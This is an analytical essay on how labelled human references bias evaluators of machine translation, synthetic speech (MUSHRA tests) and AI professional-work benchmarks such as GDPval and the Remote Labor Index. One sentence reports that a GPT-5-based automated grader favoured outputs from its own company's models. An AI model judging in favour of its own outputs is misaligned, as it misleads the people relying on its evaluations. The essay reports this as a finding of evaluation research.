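Agreement between judges was a poor way to look for bias in the first place, so Ma and colleagues designed a different test. They needed a version of each translation that was correct but had no unnecessary differences from the output. They got it by asking professional translators to post-edit the outputs, with the source in view and no reference. The translators didn't know the purpose of the study. (Developers also use post-edits as training data, which raises problems of its own.)

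A post-edit should differ from the output only where the output is wrong, so a judge comparing the two has no harmless rewording to penalise. Crowd workers scored the outputs from 0 to 100 in two separate runs, one against an ordinary reference and one against the post-edit, with at least 15 ratings per output in each run. If judges penalise unfamiliar wording, a good output that differs from the ordinary reference should score low in the first run and high in the second. If they reward resemblance, a bad output that resembles the ordinary reference should score high in the first run and low in the second.

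| Outputs | Judges' scores with the ordinary reference, correlated with post-edit scores | BLEU with the ordinary reference, correlated with post-edit scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Chinese to English | 0.885 | 0.399 |
| 70 English to Spanish | 0.854 | 0.588 |

BLEU depends on wording by design, and it often disagreed with the post-edit scores. The human judges mostly gave an output the same relative score whichever version they compared it with. Ma and colleagues reported no significant evidence of reference bias.

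Two outputs, one in each language pair, did not fit the pattern. Both scored low with the ordinary reference and high with the post-edit. In the Chinese case, the reference contained a mistake, and the judges marked the output down for not sharing it. In the Spanish case, the source was "A straightforward man". The machine translated it as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple or uncomplicated man), while the reference was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues accepted both as correct, but a judge who saw only the Spanish would think the machine had got the word wrong.

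The researchers reasonably say that one such case in each set isn't a significant problem. Still, the cases show how a reference can cause errors even when judges do their job properly. The errors came from treating one translation as the meaning of the source, and collecting more ratings wouldn't fix them because every careful judge would make the same deduction.

### How much bias a correlation of 0.885 allows

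A correlation between two sets of scores doesn't change if one set is ten points lower throughout, so this test can't detect whether a reference lowers every output's score by the same amount. It can detect a bias that affects some outputs more than others, but the correlation can still be high if that bias is moderate.

To see how large it could be, suppose that post-edit scores measure quality perfectly and that reference bias is the only other influence on the ordinary scores. If the bias is unrelated to quality, then:

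correlation = 1 / √(1 + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the bias divided by the standard deviation of quality across the outputs. A correlation of 0.885 gives s = 0.53, so the bias could be about half as large as the real differences in quality. With a bias of that size, if two outputs differed in quality by 0.3 standard deviations, comparisons using the ordinary reference would favor the worse one about a third of the time.

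This is an upper limit, because noise in the averages of 15 ratings also lowers the correlation. We don't know how well scores correlate when researchers repeat the whole exercise with the same reference. If that correlation were 0.90, there would be almost no room for bias, but if it were 0.98, most of the upper limit would remain. So the test rules out a bias as strong as BLEU's, but not one that could decide close comparisons.

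The result also depends on how much the outputs varied in quality. If the bias stayed the same size but quality varied only a third as much, the correlation would fall from 0.885 to about 0.54. Outputs from today's best systems are much closer in quality than the outputs in these experiments were, and developers mostly want to compare good outputs with each other.

### Outputs that rival the reference

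The systems in this dispute were weak. Group averages were between 1.98 and 2.74, which means a typical output expressed between "little" and "much" of the reference's meaning. The reference was nearly always better, so its occasional mistakes were small compared with the machine's.

It is no longer safe to assume that a human reference is a good standard for judging machine translations. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's main yearly evaluation and ranks a professional human translation alongside the machine translations. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human version reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. From English to Russian, it scored 70.5 out of 100, against 83.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. From English to Icelandic, it was still well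 ahead, by 87.5 to 77.6. A labelled reference would therefore be a reasonable standard for Icelandic but a misleading one for Russian, and developers would need to test the reference itself to find this out.

A human translation can also be a good standard for one quality and a poor one for another. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave 13 professional translators eight Russian versions of each English passage from WMT's 2024 evaluation, one of them by a human translator. They had no time limit, and they took a median of 6.3 minutes for each version of a passage and found about seven times as many errors as the official evaluation, where the median was 34 seconds.

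The human translation ranked first on the official judges' error marks but behind two systems on the professionals' marks. When the professionals scored accuracy and fluency overall, it tied with the better of those two systems. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate but less fluent than the human translation. Judges who used that translation as their standard might push a model towards better Russian but away from some correct renderings of the English.

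These judges differed from the official ones in skill, time and instructions, and they saw eight versions together, so we can't tell from the study how much each difference contributed. The study does show that quick judgments can miss most of the errors that separate a good output from a good reference. The crowd workers in the test by Ma and colleagues may have agreed with themselves across two references partly because they missed subtle errors both times.

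### Ratings, choices and side-by-side judgments

If the reference is just another translation, judges can treat it as a candidate instead of the standard. They then compare the translations with each other and check them all against the source. The evidence from translation is mixed on whether people find such comparisons easier than scoring, though much of the preference-training literature assumes they do.

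Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected five-point ratings and pairwise choices for translations. The two were about equally reliable, both between judges and when the same judge repeated the task. Ratings became more reliable than pairwise choices once the researchers standardised the ratings, adjusting for how strict each judge was and how much of the scale they used. Some of the inconsistency in ratings therefore comes from judges using the scale differently, which developers can correct for without a baseline. A reward model also learned more easily from the ratings.

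Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested whether seeing two translations together helps evaluators. Professional translators evaluated the same news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

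| Measure | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Pairs judged equal, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Pairs judged equal, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Most of the gain in agreement came from marking errors side by side. Judges who only chose the better translation, which is the format closest to an ordinary preference pair, agreed hardly more than judges who saw one translation at a time. Judges who marked errors side by side were also far more consistent when both translations contained the same error. For Chinese to English, they marked the same words in both 67.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for judges who saw one translation at a time.

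Some evidence suggests that the judges became more accurate as well as more consistent. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one Chinese-to-English system and found many accuracy errors that the judges had marked when they saw translations side by side but missed when they saw the translation alone. This fits Hsee's finding that people give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge in isolation when they evaluate options together. Timing may also have contributed, since the single judgments were made in 2023 and the side-by-side judgments in 2024.

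One of the German comparisons had judges compare GPT-4's translations with human reference translations, treating both as candidates. The human translations won clearly both when judges saw one translation at a time and when they only chose the better of the two. When judges marked errors side by side, the two were almost equal. GPT-4's translations were also paired with another system's, and GPT-4's error score was nearly the same in both pairings (−0.31 beside the human translations and −0.29 beside the other system's). Being shown beside a strong human translation therefore didn't make GPT-4 look worse, though this is a single case, and the other system was good too.

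*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects across ten English-to-Japanese translations of each text, nine by machines and one by a human. Professional translators saw one to four translations at a time, marked errors and gave scores from 0 to 100.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two judges' scores | Average gap between one judge's repeated scores | Errors marked per passage | Human translation's score minus Gemini's |
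|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | −4.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | −4.2 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | −1.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing judges three translations at once, which was the fastest arrangement and produced the most agreement between judges. However, judges were less consistent with themselves when they saw two or three translations than when they saw one. They also marked fewer errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that comparing translations helps judges notice errors they would otherwise miss.

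Judges showed a small contrast effect, scoring the same translation about half a point lower out of 100 when it appeared beside a stronger one. WMT can tolerate this because it averages over many random groupings.

Scores were also closer together within a screen than across screens. With three translations, the average gaps were 12.9 and 17.8 points. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign of consistency, since a judge applies one standard to the whole screen. It could equally be assimilation, with each score pulled towards the others. Distinguishing the two would require an outside measure of quality, which the experiment didn't have.

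The last column of the table suggests a larger effect. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when judges saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. Zouhar and colleagues don't test this change for significance. If the change is real, judges valued something in the human translation that they noticed only when comparing it with others.

Who the judges are may matter more than any of this. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, the human translation from English to Japanese came first, 3.4 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zouhar and colleagues reused part of the same material, and their judges, who saw one translation at a time, scored the human translation 4.9 points below Gemini's. The passages and guidelines also differed, but the change of about eight points is far larger than the half-point effect of a strong neighbouring translation.

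### What WMT judges see now

WMT's judges now see the source but no reference. In the 2025 evaluation, they saw the original text, a screenshot of the social media post or the video, and they scored the human translation as another anonymous entry. Kocmi and colleagues still used references in some of the automatic metrics for choosing which systems people would evaluate. They also used metrics that don't need a reference, partly to limit bias when the reference is poor.

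Evaluators probably switched for practical reasons. Ma and colleagues defended references in 2017, arguing that judges who read one language are easier to find, that crowd workers would ignore the source if they could, and that judging from the source alone takes much longer. These arguments matter much less when evaluators hire bilingual professionals, as WMT did for many language pairs in 2025. Judging from the source also lets evaluators score the human translation, which they can't do while using it as the standard. Fomicheva and Specia's recommendation has therefore prevailed, even though their statistical evidence for it didn't hold up.

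For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to show judges several translations at once and to provide no human reference for many language pairs. The conference's findings paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, which suggests the plan went ahead. Without a human reference, the judges' only fixed standard is the source, but the other translations on the screen still act as baselines, and these change from one screen to the next.

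References are still available for some language pairs as input to automatic metrics. According to the WMT (2026) task description, they are machine translations that people have post-edited or that software has selected and reviewed. Ma and colleagues gave every output its own post-edit, so no system gained an advantage. A single post-edit shared by all systems will keep some wording from the system that produced the original translation, and a metric that scores outputs higher for resembling the reference may give that system an advantage.

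## Listeners who compared synthetic speech with a human recording

Translation judges at WMT no longer see a reference, but many researchers who test synthetic speech still play listeners a human recording and tell them it is the standard. This raises the same worry as in the translation dispute, because a system can read a sentence well but differently from the human. Speech research has more direct evidence, though, because one team ran the same listening test with and without labeling the human recording as the standard, and also had listeners compare the systems with that recording blind.

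### How a MUSHRA test works

The team studied MUSHRA, short for Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor. The International Telecommunication Union sets out its rules in the standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

1. The listener plays the reference, a high-quality recording of about ten seconds that carries a label saying what it is.
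2. The same screen offers unlabelled clips of the same passage. These are each system's version, a hidden copy of the reference, and at least two anchors, which are versions that the researchers degraded on purpose. The standard anchors lack all sound above 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz, so they sound muffled.
3. The listener switches between clips at will and gives each one a mark from 0 to 100, on a scale with five equal bands from "bad" to "excellent". The sample instructions tell listeners to give at least one clip 100, because the reference is among them.
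4. The researchers discard any listener who marks the hidden copy below 90 on more than 15% of the passages.

Audio engineers use the word "anchor" only for the degraded clips, although the human recording is just as much a fixed point.

The ITU wrote these rules mainly with codecs in mind, the programs that compress sound for broadcasting and streaming. A codec is meant to reproduce its input, so the original recording is the best possible result and every audible difference is damage. The standard therefore defines basic audio quality as covering "any and all detected differences between the reference and the object". A listener who marks down the hidden original has probably failed to recognize it, so the rejection rule is a sensible check on hearing and attention. The anchors show listeners what known levels of poor quality sound like, which should keep their use of the scale stable.

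Speech synthesis systems start from text, so they have no original recording to reproduce. An actor's recording is one good reading among many, and a system might produce a better one. The ITU also intended MUSHRA for audio of intermediate quality. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and the standard warns that results may be invalid if most systems score above 80.

### With and without the label

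Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, collected 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers of Hindi and Tamil. They tested FastSpeech 2, StyleTTS 2 and VITS in each language. Each listener rated 100 sentences in one of four versions of the test. Two versions included a labelled reference and a hidden copy of it, and the other two included only the hidden copy. Listeners either gave each clip one overall mark or filled in a scoresheet, from which a formula calculated the mark. About 100 people per language took each single-mark version, and 20 took each scoresheet version.

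| Version | Human recording (hidden copy) | Best system | Best system's lead over the worst | Average standard deviation of the systems' marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, one mark, label | 84.18 | 67.65 | 3.48 | 21.7 |
| Hindi, one mark, no label | 76.39 | 68.75 | 6.76 | 22.3 |
| Hindi, scoresheet, label | 90.87 | 75.62 | 2.89 | 11.6 |
| Hindi, scoresheet, no label | 88.63 | 85.68 | 4.17 | 11.3 |
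| Tamil, one mark, label | 85.22 | 71.38 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| Tamil, one mark, no label | 78.69 | 76.64 | 9.87 | 18.4 |
| Tamil, scoresheet, label | 94.61 | 88.82 | 6.86 | 7.8 |
| Tamil, scoresheet, no label | 95.99 | 91.10 | 8.23 | 9.6 |

The best system was VITS in Hindi and StyleTTS 2 in Tamil. In a separate comparison, 15 listeners per language heard each system's clip and the human recording without knowing which was which, and scored the difference from −3 to +3. Tamil listeners rated StyleTTS 2 0.24 points above the human recording, preferring it in 54% of comparisons and the human in 41%. Hindi listeners rated VITS 0.10 points below the human recording.

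The human recording had a larger lead over the synthetic speech when it was labelled. In Tamil, it led StyleTTS 2 by 13.8 points with the label and 2.1 without it. In Hindi, it led VITS by 16.5 points with the label and 7.6 without it. Varadhan and colleagues attribute this to what they call reference-matching bias, in which listeners try to match each clip to the reference and so give too low a mark to a system that sounds different from the human but is just as good.

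Their explanation fits the Tamil results better than the Hindi ones. Without the label, StyleTTS 2 gained 5.3 points in Tamil and the human recording lost 6.5. In Hindi, VITS gained only 1.1 points and the human recording lost 7.8. The label in Hindi seems mostly to have raised the mark of the hidden copy, since a listener who has just played the labelled clip can recognise the copy and will expect it to deserve a high mark.

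Some of the remaining gap in Hindi may be real, since blind listeners also rated VITS below the human recording, though only by 0.10. They rated FastSpeech 2 below VITS by 0.56. In the labelled test, VITS scored 16.5 points below the human recording and 3.5 points above FastSpeech 2. Compared with the blind ratings, the human recording's lead over VITS was far too large when the recording was labelled, and still somewhat too large when it wasn't.

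With one overall mark, removing the label didn't change the order of the three systems in either language. With the scoresheet, the only change was that the two weaker Tamil systems, which were nearly tied, swapped places. But removing the label widened the best system's lead over the worst every time, both with one overall mark and with the scoresheet. Under the loss-aversion rule, the lead should have shrunk, because differences should count for more when every system falls short of the reference. The ITU's standard has a more useful observation, that listeners may miss differences between two systems if they compare each one only with the reference. A label may encourage them to do that.

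The label also did not make the marks more stable. When listeners gave one overall mark, the spread of the systems' marks was almost the same with and without the label.

The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because different people took each version. The published 95% intervals are about ±0.4 points, but they match what we'd get by treating the 11,300 Hindi marks from 113 people as independent. If listeners' personal averages varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would be closer to ±1.8. The Tamil changes would still be statistically significant with intervals that wide.

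A bigger problem with the Hindi result is that the gap shrank by about as much in a test that kept the label. Varadhan and colleagues also ran the original labelled test in Hindi with two extra entries, a strong system called XTTS and a repeat of VITS. The human recording scored 76.39 and VITS 68.99, a gap of 7.4 points, which is about the same as the gap without the label. The smaller gap could come from including a better system or from using a different panel of listeners (about 20 people, judging by the intervals). Careless marking is an unlikely explanation, because the two copies of VITS scored within about half a point of each other.

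An English test with 30 listeners supports the general finding. With the label and one overall mark, StyleTTS 2 scored 73.27 and the human recording 82.62. With the scoresheet and no label, they scored 78.47 and 79.57, and blind listeners favoured StyleTTS 2 by 0.21. The label and the scoring method changed together, so the English data can't separate their effects.

### What the scoresheet did

Varadhan and colleagues suspected that listeners disagreed partly because they cared about different things. In a survey of 89 participants, 56% preferred a clip with an excellent voice and two mispronounced words to one with an average voice and no mistakes, while 33% preferred the clip without mistakes. The scoresheet settles such trade-offs in advance. Listeners rate three qualities from 0 to 100 and count six kinds of error, and the formula is:

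score = (liveliness + voice quality + rhythm) / 3
− 5 × (mild mispronunciations + unnatural pauses or changes of speed + digital artefacts + sudden changes of energy)
− 10 × severe mispronunciations
− 25 × skipped words

(The formula also caps how many mispronunciations count.)

With the label still in place, the scoresheet cut the standard deviation of marks by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. Some of this drop occurs because the formula leaves the lower part of the scale mostly empty. The guidelines suggest 70 for a robotic delivery, 60 to 70 for a persistently robotic voice and 60 for speech that is much too fast or slow. If a listener follows them, a clip with no countable errors can't score much below 63.

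The scoresheet probably did make the test better at distinguishing between systems, though. If the formula had only compressed the scale, the best system's lead over the worst would have shrunk by about the same proportion as the spread of marks. Instead, the lead fell slightly in Hindi, from 3.5 to 2.9 points, and rose slightly in Tamil, from 6.4 to 6.9. Relative to the spread of marks, it grew by about half in Hindi and more than doubled in Tamil.

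It is harder to say whether the marks are more accurate. Varadhan and colleagues chose the weights after months of feedback from listeners, and another team might not agree that one skipped word is as bad as five clicks. Listeners could revise their entries if the calculated mark looked wrong, but they did so in only 1.3% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the formula matched listeners' opinions. It may also be an anchoring effect, because a number already on the screen is easy to accept. In English, the spread of marks did not fall significantly.

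The Hindi rows show that marks can become more consistent without becoming much less biased. The scoresheet nearly halved the spread of marks, but the human recording still led VITS by 15.3 points, almost as much as before. The lead fell to 3.0 points only when the researchers also removed the label.

In Tamil, FastSpeech 2 scored marginally higher than VITS on the scoresheet with the label, which reversed their order. In a direct blind comparison, listeners preferred FastSpeech 2 by 0.13, so the two were close to a tie.

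### High and low anchors

The anchor in the Hindi test was a human recording muffled by the 3.5 kHz limit. It scored 70.81, higher than any of the three systems. For Tamil, Varadhan and colleagues made a much worse anchor by damaging the output of StyleTTS 2. They flattened its pitch, slowed it down, added mispronunciations, and made it skip or repeat words in a fifth of the clips. This anchor scored 20.08, but the other systems' scores weren't especially high. They concluded that a good anchor unfairly lowers other systems' scores, while a bad one seems to have no effect.

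The data can't support either part of this claim, because the tests never used both anchors in the same language. The Hindi and Tamil tests also differed in their voices, listeners and trained systems. Neither language was tested without an anchor, so the data don't show what marks listeners would have given without one.

Varadhan and colleagues also thought the muffled recording scored well because it resembled the labelled reference. But its score rose by a point when they removed the label, which counts against that explanation. It may have scored well simply because it sounded human. In *Macedonian Speech Synthesis for Assistive Technology Applications* (Sofronievski, Velovska and colleagues, 2022), 21 listeners compared four synthetic voices with the same kind of anchor and preferred the anchor to all four. The researchers suggested that an artificial voice bothered people more than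 a muffled natural one.

Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, ran a more suitable experiment, although on codecs. Listeners rated the same four codecs with either a poor anchor or a better one. The codecs scored lower with the better anchor, and the scores of three of them were further apart, so the first half of the Hindi and Tamil conclusion may be right. The result also means that no anchor is obviously neutral, because the poor anchor could equally have been raising the scores.

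The anchor even affected which of two codecs, Stablecodec and ESC, scored higher. In MUSHRA-1S, Lechler and Balić's own method, listeners hear one system at a time with a fixed reference and anchor. Stablecodec scored below ESC with the poor anchor, and a repeat of the test gave the same result. With the better anchor, Stablecodec scored higher. In the standard test, where listeners heard all the codecs together, Stablecodec did not score below ESC with either anchor. The researchers suspected that the poor anchor's particular flaws caused the reversal, but they couldn't fully explain it.

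Schinkel-Bielefeld found that expert listeners also shifted their scale when the quality of an anchor changed, by up to 60% of the change. At that rate, a 5-point difference between anchors could move other marks by 3 points, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst Hindi systems in the labelled test.

The ITU advises researchers to choose anchors with the same kinds of flaw as the systems they test. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, found in a pilot that a muffled anchor made codecs harder to judge, so they used a heavily compressed recording instead. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable anchor for synthetic speech. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) even says that a true MUSHRA test for it doesn't exist, because there are no anchors.

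Training also affects ratings. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of audio quality ratings, one group of listeners rated the 7 kHz anchor too low, and modified training strongly affected another group. The researchers suggest that the wording of the ITU's instructions may influence how people rate anchors.

### Rejecting listeners who dislike the reference

The rejection rule assumes that the hidden copy deserves at least 90. In the labelled tests with one overall mark, it averaged 84 in Hindi and 85 in Tamil, so a listener whose marks clustered around those averages would fail. In the survey, only 42% of participants rated a set of reference recordings "excellent". Listeners who fail may have been attentive but not very impressed by the recording.

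Varadhan and colleagues applied the rule to the Hindi data with increasingly strict thresholds. The human recording's average rose, the systems' averages fell, and the order of the systems stayed the same. The rise follows from the rule, which removes listeners who gave the recording low marks, but the systems' averages would also have risen if the remaining listeners had only been more generous. These listeners seem to have distinguished more sharply between the recording and everything else.

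Lechler, Moradi and Balic's crowdsourced test has stricter training. Workers must rank the reference highest and the anchor lowest within three attempts before they can start. This requirement is reasonable for testing codecs, but in the Hindi test it would have excluded people who shared the average opinion that a muffled human recording sounded better than the synthetic voices.

Their results also show why repeatability is a limited check. They ran the test twice, several months apart, on each of two crowdsourcing platforms. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 on Amazon's MTurk and 0.98 on Prolific. MTurk was slightly more repeatable, but its scores agreed less with those of expert listeners, with a correlation of about 0.90, compared with about 0.95 for Prolific.

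A recent test of chatbot answers still relied on the assumption that the reference should be rated highest. In *Ready to Speak*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) had 14 listeners rate answers from a coffee-ordering assistant, all read aloud by the same synthetic voice. The reference answer, written to sound natural when spoken, averaged 94.7, and the researchers took this as confirmation that listeners had used the scale as intended. The three models averaged 68.3, 55.9 and 51.4.

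On an automatic 1-to-5 score for problems such as symbols and abbreviations, the gold answers got 4.84, the best model 4.65 and the other two about 4.0. The best model was close to the gold answers on this score, but listeners put it closer to the other models. The reference may have had the same exaggerated lead as in the Hindi and Tamil tests, or listeners may have heard errors that the automatic score didn't reflect, such as the best model's "three point forty-five dollars" for $3.45. A version of the test without the reference would help distinguish between these explanations.

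### How the other clips change the marks

Listeners' ratings depend on the whole set of clips as well as on the reference and anchor. Listeners tend to use the full scale even when every clip is good, which researchers call range-equalizing bias.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this bias with recordings from 187 sources, mostly synthetic voices. In an earlier test, listeners had rated recordings from all 187 on a scale from 1 to 5, one clip at a time, with no labelled reference. New groups of listeners then heard only the 93, 46, 23 or 11 highest-rated sources. One system in the top 11 scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the original test. None of the 11 had received a rating of 1 in the original test, but listeners gave many 1s when the test included only those 11.

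Cooper and Yamagishi chose the top 11 by their earlier scores, so luck had probably raised some of those scores, which would have dropped in any repeat. But each of the 11 had more than 300 ratings in the original test, so luck can't explain much of a 1.28-point fall. Listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality, since most of their marks were still high.

The narrower test was also better at separating good systems. Among the top 11 systems, 25 of the 55 pairs had a statistically significant difference, up from 2 in the original test. Some of those differences may reflect the tastes of the 24 listeners, who each rated every system 16 times. The order changed a good deal, but only among systems that the original test hadn't separated.

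MUSHRA's fixed points reduce this problem but don't remove it. Cooper and Yamagishi cite earlier experiments in which MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of good and bad clips, even though the anchors stayed the same. Balyka and Zielinski tested more than 120 listeners and found that a lopsided mix distorted the scale more than its printed labels did. Zielinski concludes from years of such results that listening tests are inherently relative, and warns researchers not to interpret a score as "good" or "excellent" because of where it falls on the scale. This weakens Varadhan and colleagues' argument that the scoresheet helps by moving the best systems into the "excellent" band where they belong. The blind comparisons show that those systems are close to the human recording, but they don't show what score either should get.

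The same bias may make old systems seem to get worse. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a well-known speech system, scored 4.53 out of 5 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The listeners, sentences and training data differed, so these scores aren't strictly comparable, but newer and better competitors may have lowered the later scores.

Researchers also use listeners' ratings to train models that predict the quality of new speech, and they trained several on ratings from the original test of 187 sources. Cooper and Yamagishi expect such models to have trouble ranking systems of similar quality, because the wide range of quality in that test hid the differences between the best systems.

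## Experts who compared model work with a professional's

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks of professional work released in 2025, differ in whether judges are told which version a human made. GDPval hides the source from its expert judges, while the Remote Labor Index shows judges the human's work first and calls it the reference. The benchmarks' first results also differed widely.

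### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

Human experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. For each task, an expert from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

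Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better. The paper also says that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure. In the paper's cost analysis, the win rate is 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o.

The 47.6% counts ties in the model's favour, so parity would be a score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% of comparisons and score 55% on wins plus ties. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the public leaderboard reports wins alone as well as wins plus ties.

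Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The measure gives full credit when two experts reach the same verdict and half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, and Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because those models' work was easier to tell from a professional's. But some of that higher agreement would occur by chance. Two experts who each picked the human's work 87.5% of the time at random would agree 78% of the time. For a model near parity, the same calculation gives 50%, so agreement of around 70% would be stronger evidence that the experts shared a judgment.

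The researchers also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. It did worse on outputs from OpenAI's more capable models, which the researchers connect with other evidence that models favour their own responses. The five-point gap between human and automated agreement is an average, so it may hide a bias towards one company's models.

### What blinding leaves in place

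Even with blinding, experts may work out which deliverable came from a model. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Nobody asked the experts to guess which deliverable was the human's, which would have been an easy way to test the blinding.

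Flaws in a file can also reveal that a model made it. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check images of its files and to avoid emojis and a non-standard hyphen. The black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Cleaner files are better work, so most of that gain may be deserved. But the prompt also removed signs that a model had made the files, so part of the gain could have come from experts who had been marking down files they recognised as a model's. A reward model trained on verdicts like these could learn to favour responses that look less like a model's, whether or not they are better.

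Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every kind of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led but win rates were low overall. If experts recognised models by their layout and penalised them for it, we might expect the models to do best in plain text, which has the least layout to recognise. The low win rates there are slight evidence against that idea, but they are not conclusive, because the occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce slides. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers ran Claude through its own app to use a new file-creation feature and gave OpenAI's models different tools.

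Blinding also doesn't correct for an unusually weak or strong baseline. Each task has only one professional's solution, and all nine comparisons for a model use it. The margin of error on the 47.6% figure therefore depends on how similar the nine verdicts are. It would be about ±2 points if they were independent and nearly ±7 if all nine always agreed. For a single occupation, with only five human deliverables, the margin would be between ±15 and ±44 points, so a ranking of occupations by win rate is not very informative.

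These baselines are probably stronger than typical professional work. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. The professional had also written the request, so they knew what a good answer should contain. A second professional working from the same request might well lose to the first more than half the time. The researchers didn't test this, and without a human-against-human result it is hard to say what win rate would put a model on par with professionals.

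### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animations and video games. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers past work, along with the brief and input files. Judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfied the brief as well as the human's did.

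The judges know which work is human. Their training told them to read the brief and review the human deliverable, and only then to assess the AI's. The human's work is a labelled reference, like the recording in a MUSHRA test, and the scale has three levels:

1. The AI deliverable doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
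3. It meets level 2 and is better overall than the reference.

The automation rate is the share of projects at level 2 or 3, by majority vote of three judges.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) time the human took | 5 hours (graded subset) | 11.5 hours |
| Does the judge know which work is human? | Not told, but may guess | Yes |
| Average time per judgment | More than an hour | 11.4 minutes |
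| Best first result, ties included | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Agreement between judges | 70.8% | 94.4% |

The gap between 47.6% and 2.5% is far too large to blame on the label. The models differed, and the Remote Labor Index projects take longer and involve much more design, audio and 3D work. Mazeika and colleagues also left out categories such as content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Judging the same projects blind would show how much the label matters, but neither team published such a test.

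In tests of synthetic speech, labelling the human recording widened its lead. The Remote Labor Index tries to limit that kind of effect by training judges to use a "zone of acceptable error". If the human deliverable has minor flaws or lacks something non-critical, judges should forgive the same in the AI's. Judges also received notes on fewer than 20 projects, including some instructions to ignore features of the human deliverable that weren't in the brief. Both rules use the reference to set a minimum, so a different but equally good design should pass. Judges may not apply the rules that way, however. They were also told to stop early and fail a project if they found a critical flaw.

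The high agreement rate is weak evidence that the judges were right, because judges who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time, slightly more often than the real judges did. The researchers audited every deliverable that judges had passed, which could only lower the scores. Two researchers also rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects and found no deliverable that judges had wrongly failed. With a sample of 50, the true rate of wrongful failures could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best model's score.

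Even so, the label probably made little difference in 2025. Judges found that 35.7% of AI deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files, and a client who asked for an eight-minute video would reject an eight-second one without needing to compare it with anyone else's. Labelling should matter more as the AI's work gets closer to the human's, and the gap has narrowed quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

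Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. The first deliverables cost an average of $2.34 to generate, whereas for Fable 5 the evaluators allowed up to $150 and 24 hours per project. They also added a second AI agent to criticise the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out.

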